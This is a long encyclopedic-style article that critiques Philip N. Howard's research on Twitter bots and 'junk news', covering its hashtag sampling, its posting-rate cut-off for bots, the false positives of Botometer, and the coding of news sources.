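# Criticisms of Philip N. Howard's research on bots and disinformation

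## Howard's project and how it gathered its data

Philip N. Howard is a sociologist and professor of internet studies at the Oxford Internet Institute, where he directs the Programme on Democracy and Technology. He first became known for books on digital media and the Arab Spring. He then led the Computational Propaganda Project, whose short reports on Twitter bots and misleading news sites reached a wide audience after the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. Critics say the project's methods misclassified people who tweet often as bots and partisan journalism as propaganda, and that research of this kind overstates how much misinformation affects the people who see it.

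### The project and its chain of inference

"Computational propaganda" is Howard's term for the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to spread misleading information over social media. From 2014 to 2016, the US National Science Foundation provided about €160,000 for a first study of how people make and detect bots. The European Research Council, an EU research funder, supported a larger project from 2015 to 2020.

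In *Computational Propaganda*, his grant proposal to the council, Howard traced his interest in bots to Syria. He suspected a hacker group loyal to the government of using them to flood the uprising's hashtags, such as #Syria and #Hama, with pro-regime posts. He proposed to interview people who write bots and people who hunt them, build a database of incidents from news reports, and develop a detector that would draw on tips from the public. He also promised "real-time" findings for journalists and policy experts. One of his stated objectives was to "demonstrate the impact of political bots", which assumed they had an impact before anyone had measured it.

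Howard wrote that identifying bots and analysing their impact were "among the most difficult research challenges facing the social and computer sciences". He noted that the platforms' engineers flagged accounts that posted too quickly, and that a person often had to confirm the suspicion before the company acted. The project's best-known reports used a much simpler method. In *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election*, Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley (2016) classed an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day on the hashtags they were following.

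The argument that critics attack has four steps. The team collected posts with political hashtags, labelled the busiest accounts behind them as automated, and labelled some of the linked websites as "junk news", the project's name for sources that fail several tests of journalistic quality. From the volume of automated posts and junk links, it concluded that someone was manipulating politics. Individual reports often took only some of these steps (the election report counted accounts and did not grade websites), but the public case drew on all four. An error in an early step can therefore make the conclusion wrong. Even if every label were correct, the conclusion would remain unproved, since a large volume of propaganda may still change few minds.

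### What the terms mean

A bot, in the broadest sense, is an account that software runs wholly or in part. Many authors add that it poses as a human. In First Draft's *The not-so-simple science of social media 'bots'*, the computer scientist Stefano Cresci distinguished fully automated bots from "cyborgs", which mix automation with human intervention, and from trolls, people who hide their identity to stir up discord. Samantha Bradshaw, a member of Howard's project, conceded there that academics use different measures of what counts as automated and called the situation "very confusing and very messy".

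BBC News' *Pro-Clinton bots 'fought back but outnumbered in second debate'* quoted the owner of one of the most prolific accounts on the project's pro-Trump list, an equities trader who used the pseudonym Joey Brooklyn. He loaded hashtags into a newsreader program, went through the results and tweeted them out. He was partly automated under a loose definition, but under the one most newspaper readers have in mind, he was a human whom the method had wrongly labelled as a bot. Howard replied that the team had used the method in other elections and that follow-up checks had shown it to be a good indicator of bot activity.

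Prevalence is the true share of bots among the accounts under study, which is easily confused with the share of posts that bots write. Kollanyi and colleagues found only 4,160 highly automated accounts among 3.7 million, or about one in 900, but those accounts produced nearly 18 percent of the posts. Wells and McMillan (2017) reported in *Scrutiny Over Fake Accounts Turns From Facebook to Twitter* that Twitter estimated spam accounts at fewer than 5 percent of its monthly users. Samuel Woolley of Howard's project told them that the figure could be as high as 20 percent. Both estimates are shares of accounts, so the 18 percent, a share of posts, can't show which is right.

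A count of posts does not measure exposure, which is what people see, or effect, which is how seeing it changes what they believe or do.

### Sampling by hashtag

The election data came through Twitter's streaming API (application programming interface), a channel that let other programs read public posts for free as users wrote them. Twitter capped the stream at one percent of all public posts worldwide at any given moment and did not disclose exactly how it chose which posts to send.

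A researcher who requests all posts from Twitter's free feed gets a small fraction of them, but one who requests particular hashtags gets the matching posts until they reach the feed's cap. Howard's team requested particular hashtags, which probably gave them nearly complete data on most days. On Election Day, however, the feed reached 170,000 posts an hour and hit the cap, compared with an average of about 90,000 an hour over the whole nine days. The sample is therefore missing an unknown number of posts from the most important day, and nobody outside Twitter could tell whether they resembled the posts that were collected. Howard's grant proposal had included money for access to the "firehose", Twitter's complete feed, but the election report relied on the free one.

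The choice of hashtags shaped the result more than the cap did. The team picked tags it judged to be in active use, added a few as they became more popular in the final week, and sorted them into camps. It counted #MAGA and #LockHerUp as pro-Trump, #ImWithHer and #NeverTrump as pro-Clinton, and #Election2016 and #iVoted as neutral. Those labels are sensible, but the team also counted #Trump as pro-Trump, and #Hillary and #Clinton as pro-Clinton, regardless of what the post said about the candidate. It therefore counted someone who wrote that #Trump was unfit for office, and used no other tag on the list, as a Trump supporter.

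The set of tags also changed from one report to the next. Kollanyi and colleagues gave these figures for their four American samples:

| Sample (2016) | Posts | Accounts | Hashtags | Share of posts from highly automated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First debate, 26–29 September | 9.0 million | 2.0 million | 52 | 23.3% |
| Second debate, 9–12 October | 11.5 million | 2.0 million | 66 | 26.1% |
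| Third debate, 19–22 October | 10.0 million | 1.6 million | 72 | 27.2% |
| Election, 1–9 November | 19.4 million | 3.7 million | 47 | 17.9% |

Samples like these can show how many posts used the chosen hashtags, how many accounts sent them, and which tags appeared together. This is useful, especially if governments do flood hashtags, as Howard believed they had in Syria. But the samples cannot show what voters in general saw, because they leave out everyone who discussed the election without a listed hashtag, everyone who read but never posted, and everyone who was not on Twitter. They also don't record how many people saw each post.

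Kollanyi and colleagues stated several of these limits themselves. They wrote that too few users shared their location to show where the support came from, and that judging sentiment on Twitter is difficult. They also wrote that they had missed posts without the chosen tags and might have included unrelated posts. They acknowledged that very active humans might post 50 times a day. They urged caution in comparing the election with the debates, because the earlier samples covered shorter periods and different days of the week and used more hashtags.

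In the abstract of their election paper, the researchers still compared the samples, reporting that political bot activity had reached "an all-time high" and that the lead of automated pro-Trump posts over automated pro-Clinton posts had widened from 4:1 at the first debate to 5:1 by Election Day. Those two ratios are correct. But *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Third U.S. Presidential Debate* had reported a ratio of 7:1, so the lead had shrunk since October, and the automated share of traffic was the lowest of the four samples. The researchers attributed the lower share to the longer sample and to owners switching off their bots after the vote. They may be right, but those explanations are also a good reason not to draw a trend through the four samples.

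### Data memos

The project called the election report a data memo. Kollanyi and colleagues described the format as a quick snapshot of current events and stated that memos "have not been peer-reviewed". The project also produced working papers, which colleagues had reviewed, and articles and books, which had gone through formal peer review.

Howard had promised his funder real-time science, and his project put speed first. The team stopped collecting election data on 9 November and dated the memo 17 November. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Second U.S. Presidential Debate* (Howard, 2016) came out on the day of the third debate, a week after its sample closed. Coverage of the Brexit research appeared on the day of the referendum, when Howard (2016), in *Beware the Brexit bots*, passed on a *New Scientist* article about bots that might be trying to sway the vote. No journal could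 have published that quickly, but nobody independent had checked the labels before the team released the numbers.

Some of the work later appeared in journals. In 2018, Howard, Woolley and the law professor Ryan Calo published an article in the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics* on bots in the 2016 campaign and their meaning for election law. But the memos were still used as evidence. In *Testimony of Philip N. Howard, Oxford University*, Howard (2018) cited a data memo when he told the US Senate's intelligence committee that misinformation had been concentrated in swing states. He also described the links in that study as "shared by voters", though public tweets do not show who voted.

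### From memo to headline

Reporters often passed on the caveats. BBC News reported that the second-debate study had not been peer-reviewed and that its method would flag some of the candidates' keenest supporters. *Trump's Twitter debate lead was 'swelled by bots'* (Silva, 2016) included a critic's point that nobody could be completely sure which accounts were real.

Press coverage went further than the findings. Howard's 2016 post on his institute's website, *One in four debate tweets comes from a bot*, relayed a *Washington Post* story under that title. The underlying finding was that about a quarter of the posts on several dozen chosen hashtags came from accounts that posted very often. "Debate tweets" is a much larger category than posts on those hashtags, and a high posting rate does not prove that an account is a bot. A press report on the election memo, which the Oxford Internet Institute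 also reposted, said that bots produced "nearly a quarter" of all posts with election hashtags. The memo's figure was 17.9 percent, with a peak of a quarter in the days before the vote.

Howard shares some of the blame for this with journalists. Before the third debate, he told BBC News that a small further rise would mean that "nearly one-third of all Twitter conversation will be automated". His data covered only the debate hashtags, a small part of all Twitter conversation, and the automated share in that sample turned out to be 27 percent. After the election, Markoff (2016) quoted him on the bots in the *New York Times* article *Automated Pro-Trump Bots Overwhelmed Pro-Clinton Messages, Researchers Say*: "They're yelling fools. And a lot of what they pass around is false news." The memo contained no test of whether any post was true. The Daily Beast then covered the same memo in *How Pro-Trump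 Twitter Bots Spread Fake News*, a story about bots spreading erroneous information to potential voters.

The memo's own abstract was less cautious than its body. Kollanyi and colleagues cautioned in the body that probably not all of their highly automated accounts were bots, but in the abstract they called the use of such accounts "deliberate and strategic" and wrote that pro-Trump programmers had "colonized" Clinton's hashtags. They based this on accounts that started early before a debate, put both candidates' hashtags in one post, and went quiet after the election, all of which enthusiastic humans also do. Markoff reported that the researchers admitted they could not tie the activity directly to either campaign, apart from a handful of joke bots from Clinton's.

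### The dispute with Twitter over data

Twitter objected from the start. Its spokesman Nick Pacilio told Markoff that anyone who thought automated spam had influenced voters or the national conversation on Twitter "fails to understand how Twitter works". The company widened its complaint in the summer of 2017, when *Our Approach Bots Misinformation* called outside research on the impact of bots "often inaccurate and methodologically flawed", on the grounds that the public API did not include the signals Twitter used to detect bots. The company would not release those signals, because bot makers could use them to escape detection.

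The argument peaked that September, when the project published its memo on swing states. BuzzFeed News' *Researchers Are Upset That Twitter Is Dismissing Their Work* reports that Twitter had received the paper in advance and responded that such research was "almost always" inaccurate. Twitter's *Update Russian Interference in 2016 Election Bots and Misinformation* argues that the streaming API delivers posts almost immediately, before Twitter removes or hides spam, so researchers' files contain posts that few people ever saw. It adds that filters against low-quality content were on by default and active for more than 97 percent of users.

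The objection is sound as a point about exposure, and it counts against treating the memos as a measure of what voters saw. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told BuzzFeed News that it did not apply to his own studies because they measured how humans engaged with bots, for instance by retweeting them, and a post that the filters had buried would draw little engagement. That defence does not cover the election memo, which counted posts. But Twitter was asking the public to take its word, because it did not publish the viewing figures it held that could have settled the matter. Persily and Tucker write in *The Challenges and Opportunities for Social Media Research* that platform officials complain that raw counts of bad content mislead without a total for comparison, while the platforms' own rules prevent researchers from getting data on exposure.

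Howard responded publicly by pressing for more data. Gorwa (2017), in *Facebook has so much more to tell us*, described an early October opinion article in which Howard and Kollanyi asked Facebook and Twitter to share data on networks and examples of Russian advertisements. In January, before the quarrel, Howard (2017) had argued in *Facebook and Twitter's real sin goes beyond spreading fake news* that only the two companies knew how pervasive fabricated stories had become. He told the Senate much the same about how many Americans had seen Russian messages and how many had been swayed by them. In his follow-up answers, *Questions for the Record*, Howard (2018) proposed a law requiring platforms to share 10 percent of all user data securely with researchers, journalists, educators and civic groups.

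Howard's case for access is strong, but it is hard to reconcile with his other claims. If only the platforms could know how far bots and false stories reached, the project did not know. Yet Howard wrote in the January article that bogus news sites had "undoubtedly influenced" some voters.

Researchers' access to data has since become worse. Bruns describes in *After the 'APIcalypse'* how Facebook and Twitter severely restricted their APIs after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had exploited Facebook users' data. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023) reported that by June 2023 Twitter was charging researchers $42,000 a month for data it had once given away, and had ordered academics to delete what they had already collected. That month Howard signed the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Academic letter Data Access in the Online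 Safety Bill* (2023), part of a campaign to write researchers' access into British law. Three years later, Smart Data Research UK was still asking, in its *Written evidence to the House of Commons Science Innovation and Technology Committee* (2026), for a legal right to request data like the one in the European Union's Digital Services Act. A critic would now struggle to get the posts needed to rerun the 2016 samples with different hashtags or a different rule for spotting bots.

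## Counting bots by how often an account posts, and by Botometer

Howard's team classified accounts as automated using a threshold of 50 posts a day on the tracked hashtags, or 450 over the nine days of the election sample. The team did not consider an account's age, its followers or the software it posted from. The 4,160 accounts that reached the threshold sent 17.9 percent of the 18.9 million posts the team analysed.

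### Who posts 50 times a day?

That share comes to about 3.4 million posts, or roughly 90 a day for each flagged account. A few extreme accounts pull the average up. The busiest 20 averaged over 1,300 posts a day, close to one a minute around the clock, which would be hard to do without software. The busiest 100 averaged about 500. The other 4,060 averaged about 80 a day, or five an hour over a 16-hour day. A keen supporter can reach that pace by retweeting, which takes a couple of taps. Those 4,060 accounts sent about 87 percent of the posts the team attributed to high automation, so the 17.9 percent figure depends mostly on accounts that could plausibly be people.

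The researchers still had reason to suspect the accounts. They counted only posts with the tracked hashtags, so the accounts' total output was probably higher. Kollanyi and colleagues accepted that some bots post too rarely to reach the threshold, but they thought automation "probable" among the accounts that did. First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, a piece for journalists about the 2017 British election, defended the rule by arguing that flooding a topic requires either a few accounts that post a lot or many that post a little, and that running many accounts is much more expensive. The article called the Oxford definition "generally right, workable and credible", but acknowledged that the definition sometimes flags prolific journalists.

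That is a good argument for using the rule to pick accounts for a closer look. The team could have made a first check of the rule using accounts that declared themselves bots, which it had found by searching account names and descriptions for the word "bot". The researchers wrote that these accounts were a small proportion of the total, but did not say how many there were or how many of them posted 50 times a day.

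The researchers first called the automation "probable" but referred to "political bot activity" in their conclusions, and in a note to one table they described everyone below the cutoff as "average human users". They also mistakenly wrote in the text that highly automated accounts produced one-third of the posts that mixed all the kinds of hashtag, but no mixed category in their table exceeds 24.5 percent.

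Their 5:1 ratio of automated pro-Trump to pro-Clinton posts also exaggerates the difference in automation between the camps. Among all accounts, pro-Trump posts outnumbered pro-Clinton posts by 2.9 to 1, so automated posts would have had the same ratio if both camps had been equally automated. Highly automated accounts wrote 22.9 percent of the pro-Trump posts and 13.6 percent of the pro-Clinton posts.

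The count also depends on the choice of hashtags, because a longer list pushes more accounts over the posting threshold even if nobody changes their behaviour. The project's four American samples rank in the same order by number of hashtags and by automated share. Four samples are weak evidence, but the lists may explain some of the rise that the team reported over the debates.

Howard and Kollanyi had used the same cut-off for the Brexit referendum. *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019) reports their result as political bots having generated almost one-third of all content. Because the cut-off is based on posting rate, the result shows only that very active accounts wrote almost one-third of the sampled posts. The same article cites Bastos and Mercea, who found 13,493 accounts that mass-retweeted hyperpartisan news and disappeared from Twitter shortly after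 the vote. That is better evidence of a coordinated operation, since it doesn't depend on posting rate alone.

### Testing the cut-off

Michael Kreil, a German data journalist, applied the rule to 306,954 accounts whose owners Twitter had verified. He found that 4,475 of them, or 1.46 percent, had posted at least 450 times over nine days in November 2018, compared with 0.11 percent of accounts in the election sample. Those 4,475 accounts wrote 30.7 percent of all the verified accounts' posts. Kreil thought it absurd that verified users should include a higher share of bots than the users of an election hashtag, and concluded that the method was flawed.

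Kreil's comparison is weaker than it looks because he counted every post, whereas Howard's team counted only posts with the chosen hashtags, which is a much stricter test. Counting every post can put many accounts over the threshold. The First Draft article averaged accounts' whole timelines and found that almost 7 percent of those mentioning Jeremy Corbyn, and more than 10 percent of those mentioning Theresa May, passed 50 posts a day. Verified accounts can also be automated, because verification proves who owns an account, not that a person writes each post. A newspaper's verified account might automatically tweet every headline, for example.

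So Kreil's test cannot be used to calculate the rule's error rate. It does show that legitimate accounts often post at this rate, and that a small minority of accounts can write a large share of the posts without anyone running a propaganda campaign.

In *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter*, Thieltges, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2018) called a fixed cut-off like Howard's arbitrary and calculated one from their own data, about 900,000 posts containing the word "Iran". A standard statistical rule for outliers gave a cut-off of 54 posts a day. Taking the busiest 5 percent of users gave 165, which they chose to reduce errors. Neither method shows that an account is a bot, because an outlier is only unusual and even a platform without bots would have a busiest 5 percent. Thieltges and colleagues added two safeguards that Howard's team lacked. They labelled posts as bot-made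 only if at least two of four warning signs applied, such as an unusual posting app or duplicated text, and they excluded verified accounts because so many belong to news media that automate their posts.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab, a group that investigates online manipulation, used a threshold of 72 posts a day. Beatson, Gibson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automation on Twitter* that the lab averaged posts over an account's whole life. According to BuzzFeed News, the lab considered 72 posts a day suspicious and 144 very suspicious, and one of the outlet's editors came close to bot-level activity.

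Franziska Martini and colleagues (2021) compared a "heavy automation" rule with two machine-learning tools, Botometer and Tweetbotornot, on 122,884 accounts from political discussions in five Western democracies. Every method found bots in every discussion, but the results differed greatly, and the researchers warned that neither checking by hand nor combining the methods solves the basic problems. Beatson and colleagues also got significantly different results when they compared a fixed set of criteria, a manual investigation and Botometer on a pro-European hashtag. They concluded that only Twitter could confirm which accounts were bots.

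### How Botometer works

The election memo did not use Botometer, so the tool's faults affect Howard's 2016 figures only indirectly, through Botometer studies that seemed to confirm them. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) cites an estimate by Bessi and Ferrara that social bots posted 19 percent of tweets about the 2016 election, which looks very close to Howard's 17.9 percent. But Bessi and Ferrara labelled about 14 percent of accounts as bots, more than a hundred times the share that Howard's team flagged, so the two groups can't have been counting the same bots.

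*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes how Botometer scores an account. The tool downloads the account's 200 most recent posts, along with posts that mention it, and turns them into more than 1,000 numbers describing features such as profile, contacts, timing and language. It then applies a "random forest", a large set of rules learned from accounts that people have already labelled. Each rule classifies the account as more like the bots or more like the humans in that training data, and the tool combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

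On the labelled accounts, Botometer version 4 had an AUC of 0.99, meaning a 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human. The labels themselves are less certain, because Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed, objective definition of a social bot and that even experienced researchers cannot easily classify many accounts.

They also warn that a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of being a bot. A researcher who wants to count bots must therefore choose a cut-off, and in their own demonstration the choice reversed the result. They collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple's shares. Likely bots wrote a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets when the cut-off was 0.5, but a smaller share when it was 0.7.

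### Why most of the flagged accounts can be human

A detector can be right about most accounts and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 accounts are bots, and that a tool detects 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of humans:

| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Humans | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
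| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged accounts, or 27 percent, are bots. A researcher who counted the flags would report a prevalence of 6.7 percent, more than three times the true figure. Humans so outnumber bots that even a small error rate on human accounts produces more false flags than correct ones.

The same problem applies to Howard's rule. Even if all 4,160 flagged accounts had been human, the rule's false positive rate would have been only about 0.11 percent, because the sample contained 3.7 million accounts. A low false positive rate therefore would not show that the flagged accounts were bots.

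Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer's third version on 4,134 accounts, which they tracked daily for three months in 2019. The accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, openly declared bots, and accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled. They then reweighted the data so that bots made up 15 percent, an earlier estimate of their share on Twitter. With a cut-off of 0.76, which a German study had used, 41 percent of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80 percent of the bots. When they compared the declared bots with German politicians alone, 76 percent of the flagged accounts were human.

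The 15 percent is itself doubtful, because it came from an early version of Botometer. If the true figure were 2 percent, the error rates in the full dataset would imply that only about one in seven flagged accounts was a bot.

The scores also changed over the three months, with 27 percent of the newly collected bots scoring above the cut-off on some days and below it on others. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had wrongly flagged and found automation in one case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. They did not call Botometer a bad tool, and they acknowledged that version 4 performed better, but they advised anyone counting bots to check a sample by hand.

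### Checking the bots by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, made a more basic objection. An ideal classifier labels an account with features x as a bot when

p(Bot) × p(x | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) × p(x | Human).

Here p(x | Bot) is how common those features are among bots, and p(Bot) is the prevalence of bots. To set the cut-off correctly, a researcher must already know the prevalence the study is meant to measure. Gallwitz and Kreil counted 67 percent of 521,991 followers of German political parties as bots with a cut-off of 0.5, and 51.8 percent with 0.76. Keller and Klinger, who studied the parties' followers in 2017, reported 9.9 percent with the 0.76 cut-off.

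The argument is sound against unchecked counts, but a count can be corrected if the two error rates are known. In the worked example, solving 0.067 = 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) gives a true prevalence, p, of 2 percent. The error rates would have to come from hand-checked accounts of the same kind as those being counted, since Botometer did much better on American politicians than on German ones.

Gallwitz and Kreil examined 109 party followers, taken at regular intervals from the list of supposed bots, and judged that none was a bot in any meaningful sense. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years. Botometer was flagging some of the least active users on Twitter, while Howard's rule flagged the most active, which helps explain why the methods disagree.

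Gallwitz and Kreil drew their other sample from a list of 197,971 supposed bots, which Dunn and colleagues had shared from their study of vaccine posts. Of the 132 accounts sampled, 11 no longer existed. Among the remaining 121, they found 116 people or organisations with no sign of automation and five harmless automated accounts. The humans included paediatricians, a former World Health Organization director, and people who had retweeted an appeal for a dog that needed a blood donor.

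Botometer's makers had answered earlier criticism of this kind. Yang and colleagues accused some critics of cherry-picking small sets of accounts with high error rates to argue that no detection tool works or that social bots do not exist. They welcomed checking by hand, and recommended that researchers label some of the accounts in their own data before choosing a cut-off, or at least try several cut-offs.

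Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) replied to Gallwitz and Kreil in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They objected that Gallwitz and Kreil published no rules for labelling accounts, treated suspended accounts inconsistently, and counted people who cross-posted through apps as human, although Botometer's definition of a bot includes partly automated accounts. They also thought it unreasonable to call a whole field "fundamentally flawed" after testing one tool.

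The last point is fair, and the missing accounts matter because Twitter may have deleted some of them for being bots. But even if all 11 were bots, 116 of the 132 accounts in the vaccine sample, or 88 percent, would still be human. A broader definition does not help much either, because someone who tweeted once and left is not partly automated. Gallwitz and Kreil, however, went too far when they gave zero as their best guess for the number of bots following German parties. Finding none in a sample of about 110 is compatible with a true share of nearly 3 percent, which would be several thousand of the flagged accounts.

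Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's makers, concede that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and that no technical advance has held back malicious bots for long. They note that some researchers now propose looking for coordinated behaviour by groups of accounts instead.

### Bot detection since Twitter closed its data

Botometer depended on free access to Twitter's data, which Twitter withdrew in 2023. Elmas (2026) reports in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* that public checks fell from about 520 a day in June 2023 to zero by early July. The tool returned in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides past scores.

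Researchers have kept working with the Twitter data available to them. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, describes work on Twitter as limited to old datasets, which researchers cannot use to reliably verify how well a detector performs today. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) uses Black Lives Matter tweets from Twitter's discontinued academic service. The researchers collected the tweets well after the protests and warn that Twitter may have removed many bots by then, which would have led to an undercount.

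*The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025) still classes every account with a Botometer score above 0.5 as a bot, citing a natural break in the scores there. Yang and colleagues had explained in 2022 that the design of Botometer version 4 tends to split scores into two clusters, so the break is weak evidence about the accounts themselves.

Elmas used Botometer's logs to study the people who suspect bots. Between September 2020 and June 2023, members of the public made about 1.2 million checks, mostly on accounts that were older and more active than average, and often on political ones. Of the 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, the platform had suspended 22 percent by August 2026, compared with an estimated 13 percent of checked accounts in general. Public suspicion therefore has some basis, though platforms suspend accounts for many reasons besides automation.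 One reason users gave for thinking an account was a bot was how often it posted.

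## Classifying news sources as "junk news"

Howard's team sorted the websites that Twitter users linked to into categories, one of which was junk news. Two of the project's most quoted findings depend on this sorting. The first is that Twitter users shared more misinformation than professional news around the 2016 election, and the second is that Trump's supporters shared most of the junk news.

### From a description to a scoring rule

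*Social Media, News and Political Information during the US Election* (Howard, Kollanyi and colleagues, 2017), a memo on swing states, described junk news as propaganda and extreme, hyper-partisan or conspiratorial political news, published by organisations that had no professional journalists and relied on capital letters, personal attacks and emotive pictures. The description did not specify how many of these features a site needed to count as junk news.

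By February 2018 the team had a rule. Narayanan, Barash and colleagues (2018), in *Polarization, Partisanship and Junk News Consumption over Social Media in the US*, a memo that Howard co-wrote, labelled a source as junk if it failed at least three of five tests. Bradshaw, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Sourcing and Automation of Political News and Information over Social Media*, later explained how coders applied them:

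| Test | A source fails if it | How coders checked |
|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | hides its authors, editors and owners, and does not correct errors | Read its "about" pages and looked for corrections to stories that fact-checkers had challenged |
| Style | uses emotive language, personal attacks, misleading headlines or excessive capitals | Read at least five front-page stories and failed the source if three used propaganda techniques |
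| Credibility | relies on false information or conspiracy theories and does not check facts | Examined the sources cited in at least five front-page stories and consulted fact-checkers |
| Bias | is highly partisan and presents opinion as news | Consulted outside ratings of media bias or, if there were none, looked at whom it cited and how it described politicians |
| Counterfeit | imitates the look of professional news | Looked up its owner and consulted lists of known imitators |

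Partisanship alone does not make an outlet junk under this rule. Bradshaw and colleagues found some bias at both Fox News and the Huffington Post but classed neither as junk, because both generally followed journalistic standards, reported credibly and did not imitate other brands.

Narayanan and colleagues defined junk sources as those that "deliberately publish misleading, deceptive or incorrect information", but none of the five tests used to classify sources measures intent. A source can also be classified as junk for failing three tests even if it passes the one on credibility. *The Junk News Aggregator* (Liotsiou, Kollanyi and Howard, 2019) lists the conservative Daily Caller as failing only on bias, style and professionalism.

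The tests also overlap, so one practice can account for two of the three failures. An outlet that presents opinion as news fails on bias, and it may also fail on counterfeit if it writes the opinion up like a news report.

### What agreement between coders shows

Twelve trained coders labelled the sources for the 2018 memo, which listed 91 as junk. Narayanan and colleagues reported an inter-coder reliability of 0.805 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is calculated as

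α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. But the 0.805 came from the three "executive coders" who had devised the scheme, and people who write rules together are likely to read them the same way. The score does not show how consistently the full team of 12 applied the rules.

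Agreement among the coders does not show that their labels are right. Three people who all think that tabloids are junk will agree about every tabloid, even if they are wrong. The coders also consulted the same references, including Wikipedia and the website Media Bias/Fact Check, so they could agree by repeating a mistake in one of them.

Bradshaw and colleagues reported a higher alpha of 0.89 for random sets of 50 sources. Coders sorted these into all the categories of the scheme, including government websites, video platforms and online shops. They could agree on nearly all the sources and still disagree about where partisan journalism ends and junk news begins. Asking people with different politics to rate the borderline sites would have been a better check.

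The team labelled whole sites rather than individual articles. Bradshaw and colleagues defended this by arguing that junk sites often mix in factual reporting and news-agency stories to look legitimate. Checking every article would also have been impractical with millions of tweets. But the method counts every link to a listed site as junk, regardless of the article's content.

In *Oxford Study Does NOT Prove Right-Wingers Share and Believe More Fake News*, the fact-checker Schenk looked at the example links the team had published with its list. Schenk found that the example for the New York Daily News was a report that a woman accusing Trump of rape had cancelled a press conference, a story the Guardian had also covered. The example for the pollster Rasmussen Reports was an article about Clinton edging ahead in a poll. The list also included Pastebin, where anyone can post text, and the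 Drudge Report, which mostly links to other outlets. The project's figures therefore measure traffic to the listed sites, which may differ considerably from the number of misleading articles.

### Did Twitter users share more junk than news?

For the swing-state memo, Howard and colleagues collected 22.1 million tweets from 1 to 11 November 2016 and analysed the links in about 7 million whose authors had given a location. They concluded that users across the country "got more misinformation, polarizing and conspiratorial content than professionally produced news". The comparison depends on what they put in the first group. These are the link counts from the memo and from the later journal article, which used a larger election sample and added one from the week of Trump's State of the Union address in January 2018:

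| Links | Memo, election | Article, election | Article, State of the Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional news | 256,752 | 617,660 | 34,963 |
| Junk news | 203,591 | 486,446 | 21,071 |
| WikiLeaks | 48,068 | 148,366 | 3 |
| Russian sources | 7,683 | 39,457 | 145 |
| Junk, WikiLeaks and Russian combined | 259,342 | 674,269 | 21,219 |

In the memo, the combined group has 2,590 more links than professional news, a margin of 1 percent. Junk news alone has 21 percent fewer links than professional news. The team could not open another 241,688 links, more than 90 times the margin. A leaked document differs from a made-up news story, though a researcher may have good reasons to distrust WikiLeaks. Without the WikiLeaks links, the claim that the combined group exceeds professional news is false.

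The peer-reviewed version has the same problem. In their abstract, Bradshaw and colleagues reported a 1:1 ratio of junk news to professional news during the election, although only the combined group comes close to that. They also wrote that the ratio had improved by the State of the Union. It did improve, to about 1:1.7, because WikiLeaks links disappeared and professional news grew from 22 to 30 percent of all links. Junk news itself rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.1 percent.

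*Disinformation, 'Fake News' and Influence Campaigns on Twitter* (2019) used a different list and found a very different ratio. Across more than 10 million tweets, fake and conspiracy news sites received about 13 percent as many links as national news outlets. The two studies sampled Twitter differently, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but a list limited to fake and conspiracy sites will make the problem look much smaller than one that includes partisan commentary.

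Howard and colleagues also claimed in the memo that polarizing content was concentrated in swing states. For each state, they divided its share of the country's polarizing links by its share of political traffic, then took the natural logarithm, so that zero was the national average. Swing states averaged +0.05, or about 5 percent more polarizing links than their share of political traffic would predict, and the others averaged −0.02, or about 2 percent fewer. Individual swing states varied far more, from −0.38 in Iowa to +0.25 in Arizona, and Wisconsin was below average at −0.16. The difference between the averages is real in this sample but too small to justify the memo's phrase "highly concentrated doses".

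### Who shared the junk?

Narayanan and colleagues next asked which political groups shared the 91 listed sources. Over three months ending in January 2018, they studied 13,477 well-connected Twitter accounts, which they found through the followers of party politicians, and 10,691 public Facebook pages. Software grouped the accounts by whom they followed and the pages by which other pages they liked. The team then calculated each group's "coverage", the percentage of listed sources it linked to, and its "consistency", the percentage of all links to those sources that came from the group.

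The finding was about one part of the right, not Republicans in general. On Twitter, the Trump Support group made up 14 percent of the accounts but shared 96 percent of the listed sources and 55 percent of the junk links. On Facebook, the Hard Conservative group made up 8 percent of the pages but shared 91 percent of the listed sources and 58 percent of the junk links. The groups labelled Republican Party shared only 1 percent of the junk links on each platform, while the anti-Trump Resistance group shared 18 percent of those on Twitter.

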